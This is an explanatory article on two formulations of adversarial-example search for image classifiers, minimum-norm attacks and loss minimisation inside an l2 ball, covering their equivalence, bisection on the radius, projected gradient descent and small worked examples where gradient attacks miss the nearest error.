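# Minimum-norm adversarial examples and loss minimisation inside an l2 ball

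## What are the two ways to search for an adversarial input?

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Image classifiers are the usual example. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a neural network labels "whale" next to a barely altered copy that it labels "turtle".

There are two standard ways to search for an adversarial input. One is to look for the smallest alteration that causes an error. The other is to set a limit on the size of the alteration, then look within that limit for the one that pushes the model furthest towards an error. Both are optimisation problems involving the size of the alteration and the right answer's lead over its rivals. The two searches are nearly equivalent for simple models, but for neural networks the choice between them affects which adversarial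 inputs an attack finds and the results of a robustness test.

### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour one. Most papers scale each number to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so a valid image with n numbers is a point in the box [0,1]ⁿ. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits often used for testing, are 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784.

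The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class from x and outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. It preserves their order, so it doesn't change which class the classifier outputs. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit, and moving an input across it changes the label.

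The perturbation δ is the change added to x. Its size here is its l2 norm, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or the ordinary Euclidean distance between x and x + δ. The points within distance ε of x form the l2 ball of radius ε, which is a disc when there are two pixels and a solid sphere when there are three. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.28, and so does changing a single pixel by 0.28. Other norms give these two perturbations different sizes. The l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel, is 0.01 for the first and 0.28 for the second. The l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, is 7.84 for the first and 0.28 for the second. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use several such norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and decline to say which is best, since none of them matches human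 perception perfectly.

The altered image x + δ must stay inside the box to be a valid image. Strictly, each pixel value must also be one of the 256 brightness levels that an ordinary image file can store. Carlini and Wagner ignore this second constraint during optimisation and round the values afterwards. They note that rounding slightly degrades the result, and that this effect can't be neglected when an attack makes very small changes.

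An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class t that the attacker picked in advance. The nearest untargeted error is the nearest of all the targeted ones, so one can find it by running a targeted search for every wrong class and keeping the closest result. A target class can also be used only to guide the search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), for example, steers some of its runs towards a chosen class but accepts any misclassification found on the way. Untargeted errors are the main case here.

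### The two problems in full

Both searches use the attack loss L(x) to measure how close the model is to an error. L(x) is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the true class scores 5 and the others score 2 and 1, L(x) is 3. The loss is positive when the model is right, zero on the decision boundary and negative when the model is wrong.

The minimum-norm search is then:

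minimise ‖δ‖ subject to L(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

The minimum distance, ε*, is the smallest size of δ that satisfies the conditions. If the model already gets x wrong, δ = 0 satisfies them and ε* is zero. Carlini and Wagner point out that this affects averages, because the 20% of images that a classifier with 80% accuracy gets wrong need no change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance to a change in the model's own label, so their figure is positive even for an image that the model already gets wrong.

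The sign "≤" counts a tie as an error so that a smallest perturbation exists. If L had to fall strictly below zero, the sizes of successful perturbations could get arbitrarily close to ε* but never equal it. In practice, an attack steps slightly past the boundary, which is why DeepFool enlarges its final perturbation by 2%.

The ball-constrained search takes a radius ε as given:

minimise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

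If the lowest loss in the ball is zero or less, the search has found an adversarial input. If it is above zero, the ball is empty, meaning it contains no adversarial input, because ε is below ε*. The search still returns a perturbation from an empty ball, the one that brings the model closest to an error.

The names of the two searches vary from paper to paper. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call them the "min-radius form" and the "max-loss form". Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attacks, use the terms MinNorm and FixedBudget attacks, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) sorts attacks into the same families. Cinà and colleagues derive both from a single problem with two objectives, a low loss and a small perturbation, which conflict because a more confident error generally requires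 a larger change. A less demanding version of the ball-constrained search looks for any error inside the ball rather than the worst one, which is enough for a yes-or-no test at radius ε. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) contrasts attacks that aim at any perturbation below a threshold with attacks that aim at the minimal one.

Papers also differ in the sign of the loss. Liang and colleagues define their margin loss as the highest wrong score minus the true score, which is −L, and maximise it. Many other papers instead maximise cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise during training, which equals minus the logarithm of the softmax value of the true class. With two classes, maximising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising L, because cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−L)), which rises whenever L falls. With more classes, cross-entropy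 also depends on the scores of the other wrong classes, so the perturbation that maximises it may not minimise L. Its value also doesn't always determine whether the model errs. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a right answer and one above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one, but in between either is possible. Cross-entropy is therefore a surrogate loss, a smooth function that an attack optimises in place of the yes-or-no question of whether the model errs.

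### A linear classifier with two classes

There is one setting in which anyone can solve both problems by hand. Suppose there are two classes and the attack loss is linear, L(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. Adding δ changes the loss by w·δ. For a perturbation of a given size this change is most negative when δ points exactly opposite to w, and it then equals −‖w‖ ‖δ‖. To bring the loss down from L(x) to zero, the size of δ must therefore be at least

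ε* = L(x) / ‖w‖,

the score gap divided by the length of the weight vector. Geometrically this is the distance from x to the boundary, which is a straight line or a flat hyperplane, and the best perturbation runs perpendicular to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the same formula and build their method for neural networks on it.

For a two-pixel image x = (0.7, 0.9), with w = (3, 4) and b = −2.7, the gap is 2.1 + 3.6 − 2.7 = 3. The length of w is 5, so the minimum distance is 3/5 = 0.6. The ball-constrained search moves in the same direction but always by the full radius ε, reaching a loss of 3 − 5ε.

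| Radius | Ball-constrained answer | Attack loss there | Minimum-norm answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | δ = (−0.30, −0.40), size 0.5 | 0.5, model still right | δ = (−0.36, −0.48), size 0.6 |
| ε = 1 | δ = (−0.60, −0.80), size 1 | −2, model wrong | δ = (−0.36, −0.48), size 0.6 |

At ε = 0.5 the ball contains no errors, so the ball-constrained search returns a correctly classified input with a loss of 0.5. The minimum-norm search takes no radius as input, and it finds an error at distance 0.6. At ε = 1 both searches find an error, but the ball-constrained search's perturbation goes well past the decision boundary and is two thirds larger than necessary.

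The pixel range did not matter in this example because every altered image stayed inside the box. It does matter for x = (0.3, 0.9) with b = −1.5, where the gap is again 3. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary would make the first pixel −0.06, which is outside the pixel range. The smallest valid perturbation lowers that pixel only to 0 and changes the second pixel more, giving δ = (−0.3, −0.525). The minimum distance therefore rises from 0.6 to about 0.605.

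With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own such distance, which is the gap between its score and the true class's score divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The minimum distance, ignoring the box constraint, is the smallest of these. It may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, a class that scores 2 below the true class with a weight difference of length 2 is at distance 1, while a class that scores 3 below with a weight difference of length 5 is at distance 0.6.

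Neural networks have no such formula. An attack on one is a numerical search that uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to improve δ step by step. Each forward or backward pass through the model is a query, and Cinà and colleagues limit the number of queries an attack may make. Finding a perturbation that causes an error shows only that ε* is no larger than the size of that perturbation, so *Adversarial Frontiers* treats the distances its attacks return as upper bounds. A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller perturbation can cause an error, and the radius that such a proof covers is called a certified radius. Carlini and Wagner call these proofs sound but much harder to carry out in practice than attacks.

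### Where the two formulations come from

The minimum-distance idea comes from spam filtering and predates the current interest in neural networks. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) takes the notion of "minimal adversarial cost" from a 2005 paper by Lowd and Meek. It is the least a spammer must alter a message to get it past the filter. Nelson and colleagues measure the alteration with a weighted l1 distance, a natural way to count edits to an email when changes to some words count more than others.

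In 2013 two groups with different starting points developed gradient-based attacks on neural networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who came from computer security, used the ball-constrained form in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They minimised the classifier's score for the malicious class subject to a maximum distance from the original sample. They considered stopping just across the boundary but rejected it because a defender could undo such an attack by shifting the detection threshold slightly, whereas a confident error is harder to undo. Their experiments used l1 distance, not l2. For PDF files, the distance was the number of keywords the attacker added, and 5 to 10 additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier.

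Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used the minimum-norm form, with the l2 norm, the pixel box and a target class, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term "adversarial examples". They described the exact problem as hard and approximated it. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), the group wanted to see what networks had learned, not to study security, and expected that the smallest change able to alter a label would visibly alter the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible. For one small network on MNIST, the average distortion was 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square), which corresponds to an l2 size of about 1.6.

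The ball-constrained form is prominent today largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They train a model by looking for the parameters that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. They credit earlier papers with versions of this min-max problem and trace its roots to Abraham Wald's statistics of the 1930s and 1940s. They added evidence that projected gradient descent, which takes gradient steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it, solves the inner problem well enough for training. Their main experiments used l∞ balls, with l2 as a side test. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and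 45.8% under the strongest attack they report, at a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The 45.8% is the model's robust accuracy at that radius, meaning the share of test inputs it still gets right after the attack. Repeating the test at many radii gives a robustness curve, and Biggio and colleagues had already drawn curves of this kind for their PDF detectors.

Liang and colleagues report that researchers now use both forms for testing, while adversarial training normally uses the ball-constrained one. Researchers disagree about which is better for testing. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial inputs should be minimally perturbed. They argue that a real attacker would use the whole perturbation allowed to make the error as confident as possible, so security tests should do the same, and that minimal perturbations are for studying how sensitive a model is. Liang and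 colleagues prefer the minimum-norm form for evaluation because it gives a distance for every input, while a test at one radius gives only a pass or a fail.

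## When do the two searches give the same answer?

The two searches have the same solutions when the radius ε equals the minimum distance ε*. Nobody knows ε* before running an attack, but a ball-constrained search that always found the lowest loss could find ε* by trying different radii. Real attacks on neural networks don't always find the lowest loss, and when they miss it, the estimate of ε* is usually too large.

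### The lowest loss at each radius

Let V(ε) be the lowest attack loss that any valid perturbation of size at most ε can reach:

V(ε) = min L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

At radius zero the only allowed perturbation is zero, so V(0) = L(x). Suppose that the model classifies x correctly, which makes V(0) positive, and that it misclassifies at least one other image in the box. However irregular the loss is, V(ε) can't rise as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation that a smaller one does. *l1-Norm Minimization with Regula Falsi Type Root Finding Methods* (2021) gives the same argument for a related problem in signal recovery, and adds that the curve need not be convex when the loss isn't.

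V(ε) is positive exactly when the ball contains no adversarial examples, which is when ε < ε*. The minimum distance ε* is therefore the smallest ε with V(ε) ≤ 0. For the two-pixel image x = (0.7, 0.9) from the previous section, V(ε) = 3 − 5ε up to ε = 1.125, where the limits on pixel values start to constrain the search. V(ε) reaches zero at ε = 0.6, the minimum distance, and levels off at −2.7, the loss of an all-black image.

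If L is continuous, V is zero at ε*. If some perturbation in the ball of radius ε* had a negative loss, the loss would go from positive to negative along the straight line from x to the altered image, so it would be zero somewhere before the end. That point would be an adversarial input closer than ε*, which is impossible. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) prove this in *MMA Training*, using the opposite sign convention. Every solution of the ball-constrained problem at radius ε* therefore has a loss of zero and a size of exactly ε*, so it also solves the minimum-norm problem. Conversely, every solution of the minimum-norm problem solves the ball-constrained problem at radius ε*.

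A radius at which V is zero can be larger than the minimum distance, though. For example, if the loss just touches zero at distance 0.3, rises again, and drops below zero only beyond distance 0.7, then V is zero from 0.3 to 0.7, but ε* is 0.3. This is why Ding and colleagues' lemma gives an equality in one direction but only an upper bound on the minimum distance in the other.

At a larger radius, the ball-constrained answer still solves a minimum-norm problem, but one that requires the wrong class to lead by a certain margin. In the two-pixel example, the answer at ε = 1 has a loss of −2 and is the smallest perturbation that puts the wrong class 2 points ahead. The same is true at any radius where the size limit binds, meaning that no smaller ball reaches the same loss. One can therefore think of a ball-constrained attack as a search for the nearest error of a certain confidence, which ε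 sets indirectly.

*Level-set methods for convex optimization* (Aravkin, Burke and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea of swapping an objective with a constraint to the legend of Queen Dido, who had to enclose as much land as possible between a straight line and a curve of fixed length. The reverse problem is to enclose a fixed area between the line and the shortest possible curve, and the answer to both is a semicircle.

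### Bisection on the radius

Because V changes from positive to non-positive only once, bisection can find the crossing. The search starts with an interval that contains ε*, say from 0 to 4, and solves the ball-constrained problem with the midpoint as the radius. If the lowest loss in that ball is zero or less, ε* is no larger than the midpoint, which becomes the new upper end. Otherwise the midpoint becomes the new lower end. Each step halves the interval, so after k steps its length is 4/2ᵏ. A tolerance of 0.01 needs nine steps, which leave an interval of length 0.0078.

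In the two-pixel example the nine radii are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, 0.594, 0.609 and 0.602 (the last three rounded). The final interval runs from 0.594 to 0.602 and contains the true value of 0.6. If there is no obvious upper end to start from, √n will do, since no two images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 are further apart than that. For MNIST this bound is 28, and reaching the same tolerance from there takes twelve steps.

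Bisection takes few steps, but each is a full attack. According to Liang and colleagues, the standard gradient attack in AutoAttack, a widely used testing package, runs five times from different starting points with 100 iterations each. Nine such attacks would take 4,500 iterations per image. Aravkin and colleagues avoid bisection for a related reason. Bisection can raise or lower the radius, and they want it only to increase so that the solution from one ball is a valid starting point in the next. They instead use versions of the secant and Newton methods, whose guarantees require V to be convex. V generally isn't convex for a neural network, but bisection only requires that V never rises.

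To save computation during training, Ding and colleagues run one ball-constrained attack, keep the direction of the perturbation it returns, and bisect on the length along that direction to find the decision boundary. For the linear classifier this gives ε*, because the best direction is the same at every radius (as long as the pixel range doesn't interfere). For a neural network the best direction can change with the radius, so the result is only an upper bound on ε*. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) also minimise the radius in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, but they adjust it after every gradient step instead of completing an attack at each radius.

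### Three conditions

A single ball-constrained search returns a minimum-norm solution only if the solver finds the global optimum, the loss is negative exactly when the model errs (and zero on the boundary), and the radius equals ε*. Bisection on the radius removes the need to know ε* in advance, but still requires the other two conditions.

Finding the global optimum is the hardest requirement to meet. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes the exact minimum-norm problem as non-convex and NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Mixed-integer programming can solve it exactly for some small networks but takes too much computation for large ones. An exact solver for the ball-constrained problem could also find the minimum norm by bisection on the radius, so the ball-constrained problem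 can't be easy in general either.

A solver that gets stuck returns a loss above V(ε). If that loss is still zero or less, bisection makes the right decision, because the solver has found an adversarial input. If it is positive although V(ε) isn't, bisection wrongly treats the ball as containing no adversarial input and discards the half of the interval that contains ε*. In the two-pixel example, one such failure at radius 1 would move the lower end to 1, and no later step could bring the estimate back down to 0.6. Solver failures can therefore make the estimate too large but never too small, apart from the tolerance. An imperfect solver may also succeed at one radius and fail at a larger one. Reusing the perturbation found in the smaller ball prevents this, because it is also valid in the larger one.

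The attack loss L satisfies the sign condition by construction. It follows that, for any classifier that outputs scores, the perturbation with the best margin in the ball either is adversarial or shows that the ball contains no misclassified input, as Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) prove in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. A surrogate such as cross-entropy lacks this guarantee, so even a perfect solver may return a correctly classified image from a ball that contains a misclassified one. Bisection then errs in the same direction as before. The next section gives small classifiers for which this happens.

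Cross-entropy can still give rigorous bounds on ε* through the two thresholds from the previous section, log 2 and log 10 for ten classes. With a perfect solver, the smallest radius at which cross-entropy reaches log 2 is a lower bound on ε*, and the smallest at which it reaches log 10 is an upper bound. Ding and colleagues prove the lower bound in another form. They replace the highest wrong score in the margin with a smooth approximation that is never smaller than that score and, with ten classes, exceeds it by at most log 9 (about 2.2). This smooth margin crosses zero exactly where cross-entropy crosses log 2.

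If the radius differs from ε*, the search inside the ball returns a different perturbation, as the table in the previous section shows. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that ball-constrained attacks typically end on the surface of the ball, so the size of the perturbation depends more on the tester's choice of ε than on the model's robustness.

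Two perfect searches would give the same robust accuracy at every radius ε, even where they return different images. An input survives a perfect attack at radius ε exactly when the distance to its nearest adversarial example exceeds ε, and *Adversarial Frontiers* defines the ideal robustness curve by counting the inputs that meet this condition.

In adversarial training, the wrong radius can affect what the model learns. Ding and colleagues study a training step that reduces the worst loss in a ball of radius ε around an image. If ε equals the image's minimum distance, the step can't reduce that distance. If ε is smaller, this guarantee applies to a lower bound on the distance instead. If ε is larger, it applies only to an upper bound, so the distance itself may shrink. They used an attack to estimate minimum l2 distances for 500 CIFAR-10 training images on two models. At the end of training,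 37.8% of the distances were below 0.05 for the model trained at a fixed radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% for the model trained with a separate radius for each image. This result fits the theory, but the training methods differed in other ways too, such as the loss on unaltered images.

### The direction of the nearest error

The solutions of the two problems also have a geometric property in common. Suppose that L is smooth near the closest boundary point, that its gradient ∇L there isn't zero, and that no pixel is at the limit of its range. The method of Lagrange multipliers then says that the smallest successful perturbation δ satisfies

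δ/‖δ‖ + λ∇L(x + δ) = 0 and L(x + δ) = 0

for some positive number λ. The first term is a vector of length 1 that points from x to the altered image. For the sum to be zero, the gradient must point in exactly the opposite direction, so δ is antiparallel to it. The reason is that the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary. If δ met the boundary at a slant, one could slide along the boundary and get closer to x.

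The multiplier λ equals 1/‖∇L‖ and is the rate at which the size of the required perturbation grows as the required lead for the wrong class increases. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so λ is 0.2, and each extra point of lead requires a perturbation that is larger by 0.2.

For the ball-constrained problem the condition is

∇L(x + δ) + μδ/‖δ‖ = 0, with μ ≥ 0.

If the solution lies strictly inside the ball, the size limit has no effect, so μ is zero and the gradient must be zero. If it lies on the sphere and the gradient isn't zero, δ is again antiparallel to the gradient. The two problems therefore share a condition on direction, but the minimum-norm problem fixes the loss at zero, while the loss minimisation problem fixes the size of δ at ε. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives the corresponding conditions for the l∞ ball,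 where each pixel has its own limit.

*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition to measure how far an attack is from converging. In the l2 case, ignoring the pixel range, the measure is ε‖∇L‖ + δ·∇L. It is never negative inside the ball, and it is zero when the gradient vanishes or when δ has size ε and points directly against the gradient. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.5, the perturbation (−0.5, 0) gives 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. The loss there is 1.5 and the lowest loss in the ball is 0.5, so the measure equals the decrease in loss still available, as it does for any linear loss.

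Wang and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ attack at radius 8/255. They sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by the measure's value and found that the model's accuracy fell roughly linearly as the measure approached zero. Attacks that came closer to satisfying the condition tended to be stronger, but this can't show how many of them had reached a global optimum.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Take a two-pixel image, x = (0.5, 0.5), and the loss L(x + δ) = 1 − 25δ₁² − 6.25δ₂². The boundary is an ellipse around x. It is closest at δ = (±0.2, 0) and furthest at δ = (0, ±0.4), and all four points satisfy the condition. At (0, 0.4), for example, the gradient is (0, −5), directly opposite to δ, but δ is twice as long as the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. The same point also satisfies the ball-constrained condition at ε = 0.4. Its loss is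 0, but the lowest loss in that ball is −3, at (±0.4, 0).

Also checking the curvature would rule out (0, 0.4), because a small sideways step along the boundary leads to a point closer to x. But no local check can rule out a boundary point that is closer than all its neighbours but not the closest overall. For example, a linear classifier with three classes can have a locally closest boundary point for each wrong class, at distances of 1 and 0.6 on opposite sides of x. Finding the nearer one requires comparing the two distances. Pintor and colleagues therefore describe their attack as converging to a local optimum. If L is convex, any point that satisfies the condition is a global solution, but L need not be convex for a neural network.

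The assumption about the pixel range also matters in practice. In the second two-pixel example of the previous section, the smallest valid perturbation was (−0.3, −0.525), which isn't parallel to (3, 4) because the first pixel had reached black. When some pixels are at their limits, δ is proportional to the gradient only over the remaining pixels. MNIST digits have mostly black backgrounds, so many of their pixels start at a limit.

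### A consistency test on a neural network

Liang and colleagues checked whether the two forms agree in practice. They estimated the minimum distance of 60 CIFAR-10 images by solving the minimum-norm problem. They then attacked the same model with the ball-constrained form, setting each image's radius to 0.8 and then 1.2 times its estimated distance. If the estimates were exact and the ball search perfect, the attack would fail on every image at 0.8 and succeed on every image at 1.2.

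| Norm | Robust accuracy at 0.8 times the distance | Robust accuracy at 1.2 times the distance |
|---|---|---|
| l1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| l8 | 93.33% | 1% |
| Ideal result | 100% | 0% |

The two shortfalls have different causes. At 0.8, an image that fails to survive has an adversarial input within 0.8 times the distance that the minimum-norm search reported, so that estimate was at least 25% too large. With 60 images, the percentages correspond to one such image for l1.5 and four for l8. At 1.2, the ball contains the adversarial input that the minimum-norm search found, so the ball-constrained search has failed on any image that survives, whatever the true minimum distance. This happened for about eight images in l1.5 and about one in l8.

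The high figures at 0.8 are weaker evidence than they look. An image may survive because its estimate is correct or because the ball search missed an error, as it did for 13% of the images in the larger l1.5 balls. Liang and colleagues also used the same solver for both searches, so an adversarial input that is hard for one to find may well be hard for the other.

Liang and colleagues ran this test with the l1.5 and l8 norms, not l2, to show that their solver could handle norms for which they had no existing attack to compare with. The argument about V(ε) applies to any norm, but how often a solver fails depends on the norm, so these percentages aren't estimates for l2. Liang and colleagues used l2 distances only in a looser check. A perturbation's size can't increase from l1.5 to l2 to l8, so the minimum distances can't either, and the estimates followed this order for every image. An l2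 estimate could pass that check and still be much too large, as long as the l1.5 estimate was even larger.

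## Why can a search inside a ball miss the nearest adversarial input?

The lowest loss in the ball may lie further from the image than the nearest error does, in which case the attack still finds an error but overstates the distance to the nearest one. A gradient search may also stop before it reaches the lowest loss, or a surrogate loss may be lower for an image that the model gets right than for one that it gets wrong. In either of these cases, the attack may find no error at all, and the test then counts the image as robust.

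### Projected gradient descent under the l2 norm

Most ball-constrained attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Mądry and colleagues used for training. It starts at δ = 0, or at a random point in the ball, and repeats three operations:

1. Subtract α∇L/‖∇L‖ from δ, where ∇L is the gradient of the attack loss at x + δ and α is the step size.
2. If ‖δ‖ now exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖, which brings it back to the surface of the ball.
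3. Set any pixel of x + δ that is below 0 to 0, and any that is above 1 to 1.

Dividing the gradient by its length gives every step length α, however steep the loss is. An l∞ attack keeps only the sign of each entry, so it changes every pixel by the same amount. An attack that maximises cross-entropy adds the scaled gradient instead of subtracting it. The projection in the second operation works for any kind of data. For example, *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses the same formula to limit the total energy of an attack on speech.

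The two-pixel image x = (0.7, 0.9) from the first section has a loss whose gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the first step gives δ = (−0.12, −0.16) and the second gives (−0.24, −0.32), which has size 0.4. The third step would give size 0.6, so the projection shortens it to (−0.30, −0.40). The projection cancels every later step because each points in the same direction, so the attack has converged to the δ that minimises the loss inside the ball.

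Keeping pixels within their valid range can leave part of the allowed radius unused. For x = (0.3, 0.9) and ε = 0.6, the search reaches δ = (−0.36, −0.48), which would make the first pixel negative. Clipping changes δ to (−0.30, −0.48), whose l2 norm is only 0.566. Later steps recover most of the unused radius. Liang and colleagues note that applying the pixel range and the l2 ball constraints one after the other at least produces a valid image inside the ball. That image may not be the valid one closest to where the step landed.

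The step size matters more. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) make three criticisms of ordinary PGD: a fixed step size doesn't guarantee convergence even on convex problems, the method doesn't account for how many iterations are left, and it doesn't adjust to whether the loss is still improving.

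Their replacement, Auto-PGD, explores the ball with large steps, then refines the best point with smaller ones. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the diameter of the ball, and checks progress at fixed fractions of the iteration budget (iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 for a budget of 100). At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check improved the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and it didn't halve the step size at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. Each update also includes momentum by combining 75% of the newly proposed move with 25% of the previous one.

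Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 models trained for l∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss (−L). The average gains were modest. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy averaged 54.84% under the best single fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching to the margin loss lowered both figures by more than four points, so on these models the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Auto-PGD also did best most often on models trained for l2 robustness.

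Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, dispute the advantage of adaptive steps. In their l∞ tests, fixed-step PGD often did as well as Auto-PGD or better. On ImageNet, it typically came within one percentage point of the robust accuracy from a full ensemble of attacks. They also found that fixed-step PGD often gets stuck jumping between the same few points on the surface of the ball while the gradient points to a maximum outside. Each step depends only on the current point, so once a point repeats, the run will only revisit the same points. Stopping there saves up to 96% of the iterations. Exact repeats are likely in l∞ because a step has a limited set of possible directions. An l2 step can point anywhere, so these savings may not carry over.

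Some attacks need no projection because their steps can't leave the ball. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tests methods that start inside the ball and move part of the way towards the point of the ball that looks best according to the current gradient. Under l2, that point is at distance ε from the centre in the gradient's direction. These methods solve the same problem as PGD, so a perfect version of either would return an equally low loss.

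### The lowest loss may lie beyond the nearest error

Even a perfect solver can return an adversarial input that is not the nearest one. In an example called toy A, a classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes. The true class always scores 0, class 1 scores x₁ − 1, and class 2 scores 4x₂ − 6. The search starts from (0, 0), and there are no limits on the input values.

The attack loss starts at 1, because class 1 has the higher of the two wrong-class scores, −1. Class 1 ties with the true class at (1, 0), and class 2 does so at (0, 1.5), so the minimum distance is 1. Inside a ball of radius ε, the lowest loss available through class 1 is 1 − ε, and through class 2 it is 6 − 4ε.

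| Radius | Perfect ball-constrained answer | Attack loss | Size after shrinking to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| ε = 1.5 | (1.5, 0) | −0.5 | 1 |
| ε = 2 | (0, 2) | −2 | 1.5 |
| ε = 3 | (0, 3) | −6 | 1.5 |

The answer switches from class 1 to class 2 at ε = 5/3, where both give a loss of −2/3. Beyond that radius, class 2 gives the lower loss because its score rises four times as fast, although its boundary is further away. One can shorten the answer along its own direction until it reaches the decision boundary, as Ding and colleagues do during training. At ε = 2, this shortens (0, 2) to (0, 1.5), but it cannot produce the nearest adversarial input, (1, 0), which lies in a different direction.

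When scores are linear, each wrong class starts with a gap g to the true class, and the best direction closes that gap at a rate s. As in the first section, the nearest error belongs to the class with the smallest g/s. The lowest loss in the ball belongs to the class with the smallest g − sε, so s matters more as ε grows. In toy A, g/s is 1 for class 1 and 6/4 = 1.5 for class 2, whatever the radius.

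Even if the search misses the nearest adversarial input, a yes-or-no test at radius 2 gives the right answer, because (0, 2) is an error and so the model isn't robust at that radius. But a distance estimated from a single search at a radius well above ε* can be too large. Searching again at smaller radii fixes this, since the lowest loss V(ε) reaches zero at the correct distance.

In this example, an imperfect solver can find the nearest error when a perfect one would miss it. At (0, 0) the loss depends only on class 1, so gradient descent on L moves along x₁ and stops at (2, 0), with a loss of −1. It has failed to minimise the loss, because the ball contains a point with a loss of −2. But shrinking (2, 0) to the boundary gives (1, 0), which is the nearest error. The solver finds it by luck, and a small change to the scores reverses the result.

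### Gradient search can settle on the wrong class

In toy B, the true class still scores 0, but class 1 scores x₁ − 1.5 and class 2 scores 8x₂ − 8. Class 2 now has the nearer boundary, whose closest point to the start is (0, 1), so ε* = 1. Class 1 still has the higher score at the start, at −1.5 compared with −8 for class 2.

At ε = 1.2 the ball contains errors, and the lowest loss is −1.6, at (0, 1.2), but gradient descent on L from the origin doesn't find that point. Near the origin the loss is 1.5 − x₁, so its gradient has no x₂ component. The search moves along x₁ and stops at (1.2, 0), where the loss is 0.3 and the model still classifies the input correctly. Smaller steps or more iterations don't help, because every nearby point in the ball has a higher loss. The search succeeds only once the radius reaches 1.5, so bisection on the radius with this solver would return 1.5 instead of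 1.

A gradient search that starts at the image moves toward the class with the smallest initial score gap g. Using cross-entropy doesn't change this here, even though it takes all the scores into account. At the origin, class 2 has a softmax probability of only about 0.03%, so the gradient still points almost exactly along x₁.

Restarting from random points helps in two dimensions. A search with small steps reaches (0, 1.2) if it starts where class 2 already outscores class 1, which is about 11% of the disc. The chance that at least one start succeeds is therefore about 43% with five random starts and about 90% with 20. But practically no random start would reach class 2 if the image had 3,072 pixel values, as a CIFAR-10 image does, and the scores depended on only two of them. Any one coordinate of a random point in the ball is typically about ε/55, whereas the search would have to start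 with x₂ at roughly two thirds of ε.

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many random starts consistently reach similarly high losses, and took this as a sign that PGD approximates the worst case well, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). In the high-dimensional version of toy B, the runs would also agree, all ending at a loss of 0.3 while −1.6 was available. Agreement between runs shows that the starting point doesn't matter much, but all the runs may miss a better solution. Random starts can help more with neural networks than in the toy because neural networks aren't linear. Still, *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* cites work by Tashiro and colleagues suggesting that random starts can have nearly identical scores, so that many restarts produce similar results. They instead use the first few iterations to push the scores in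 a random direction.

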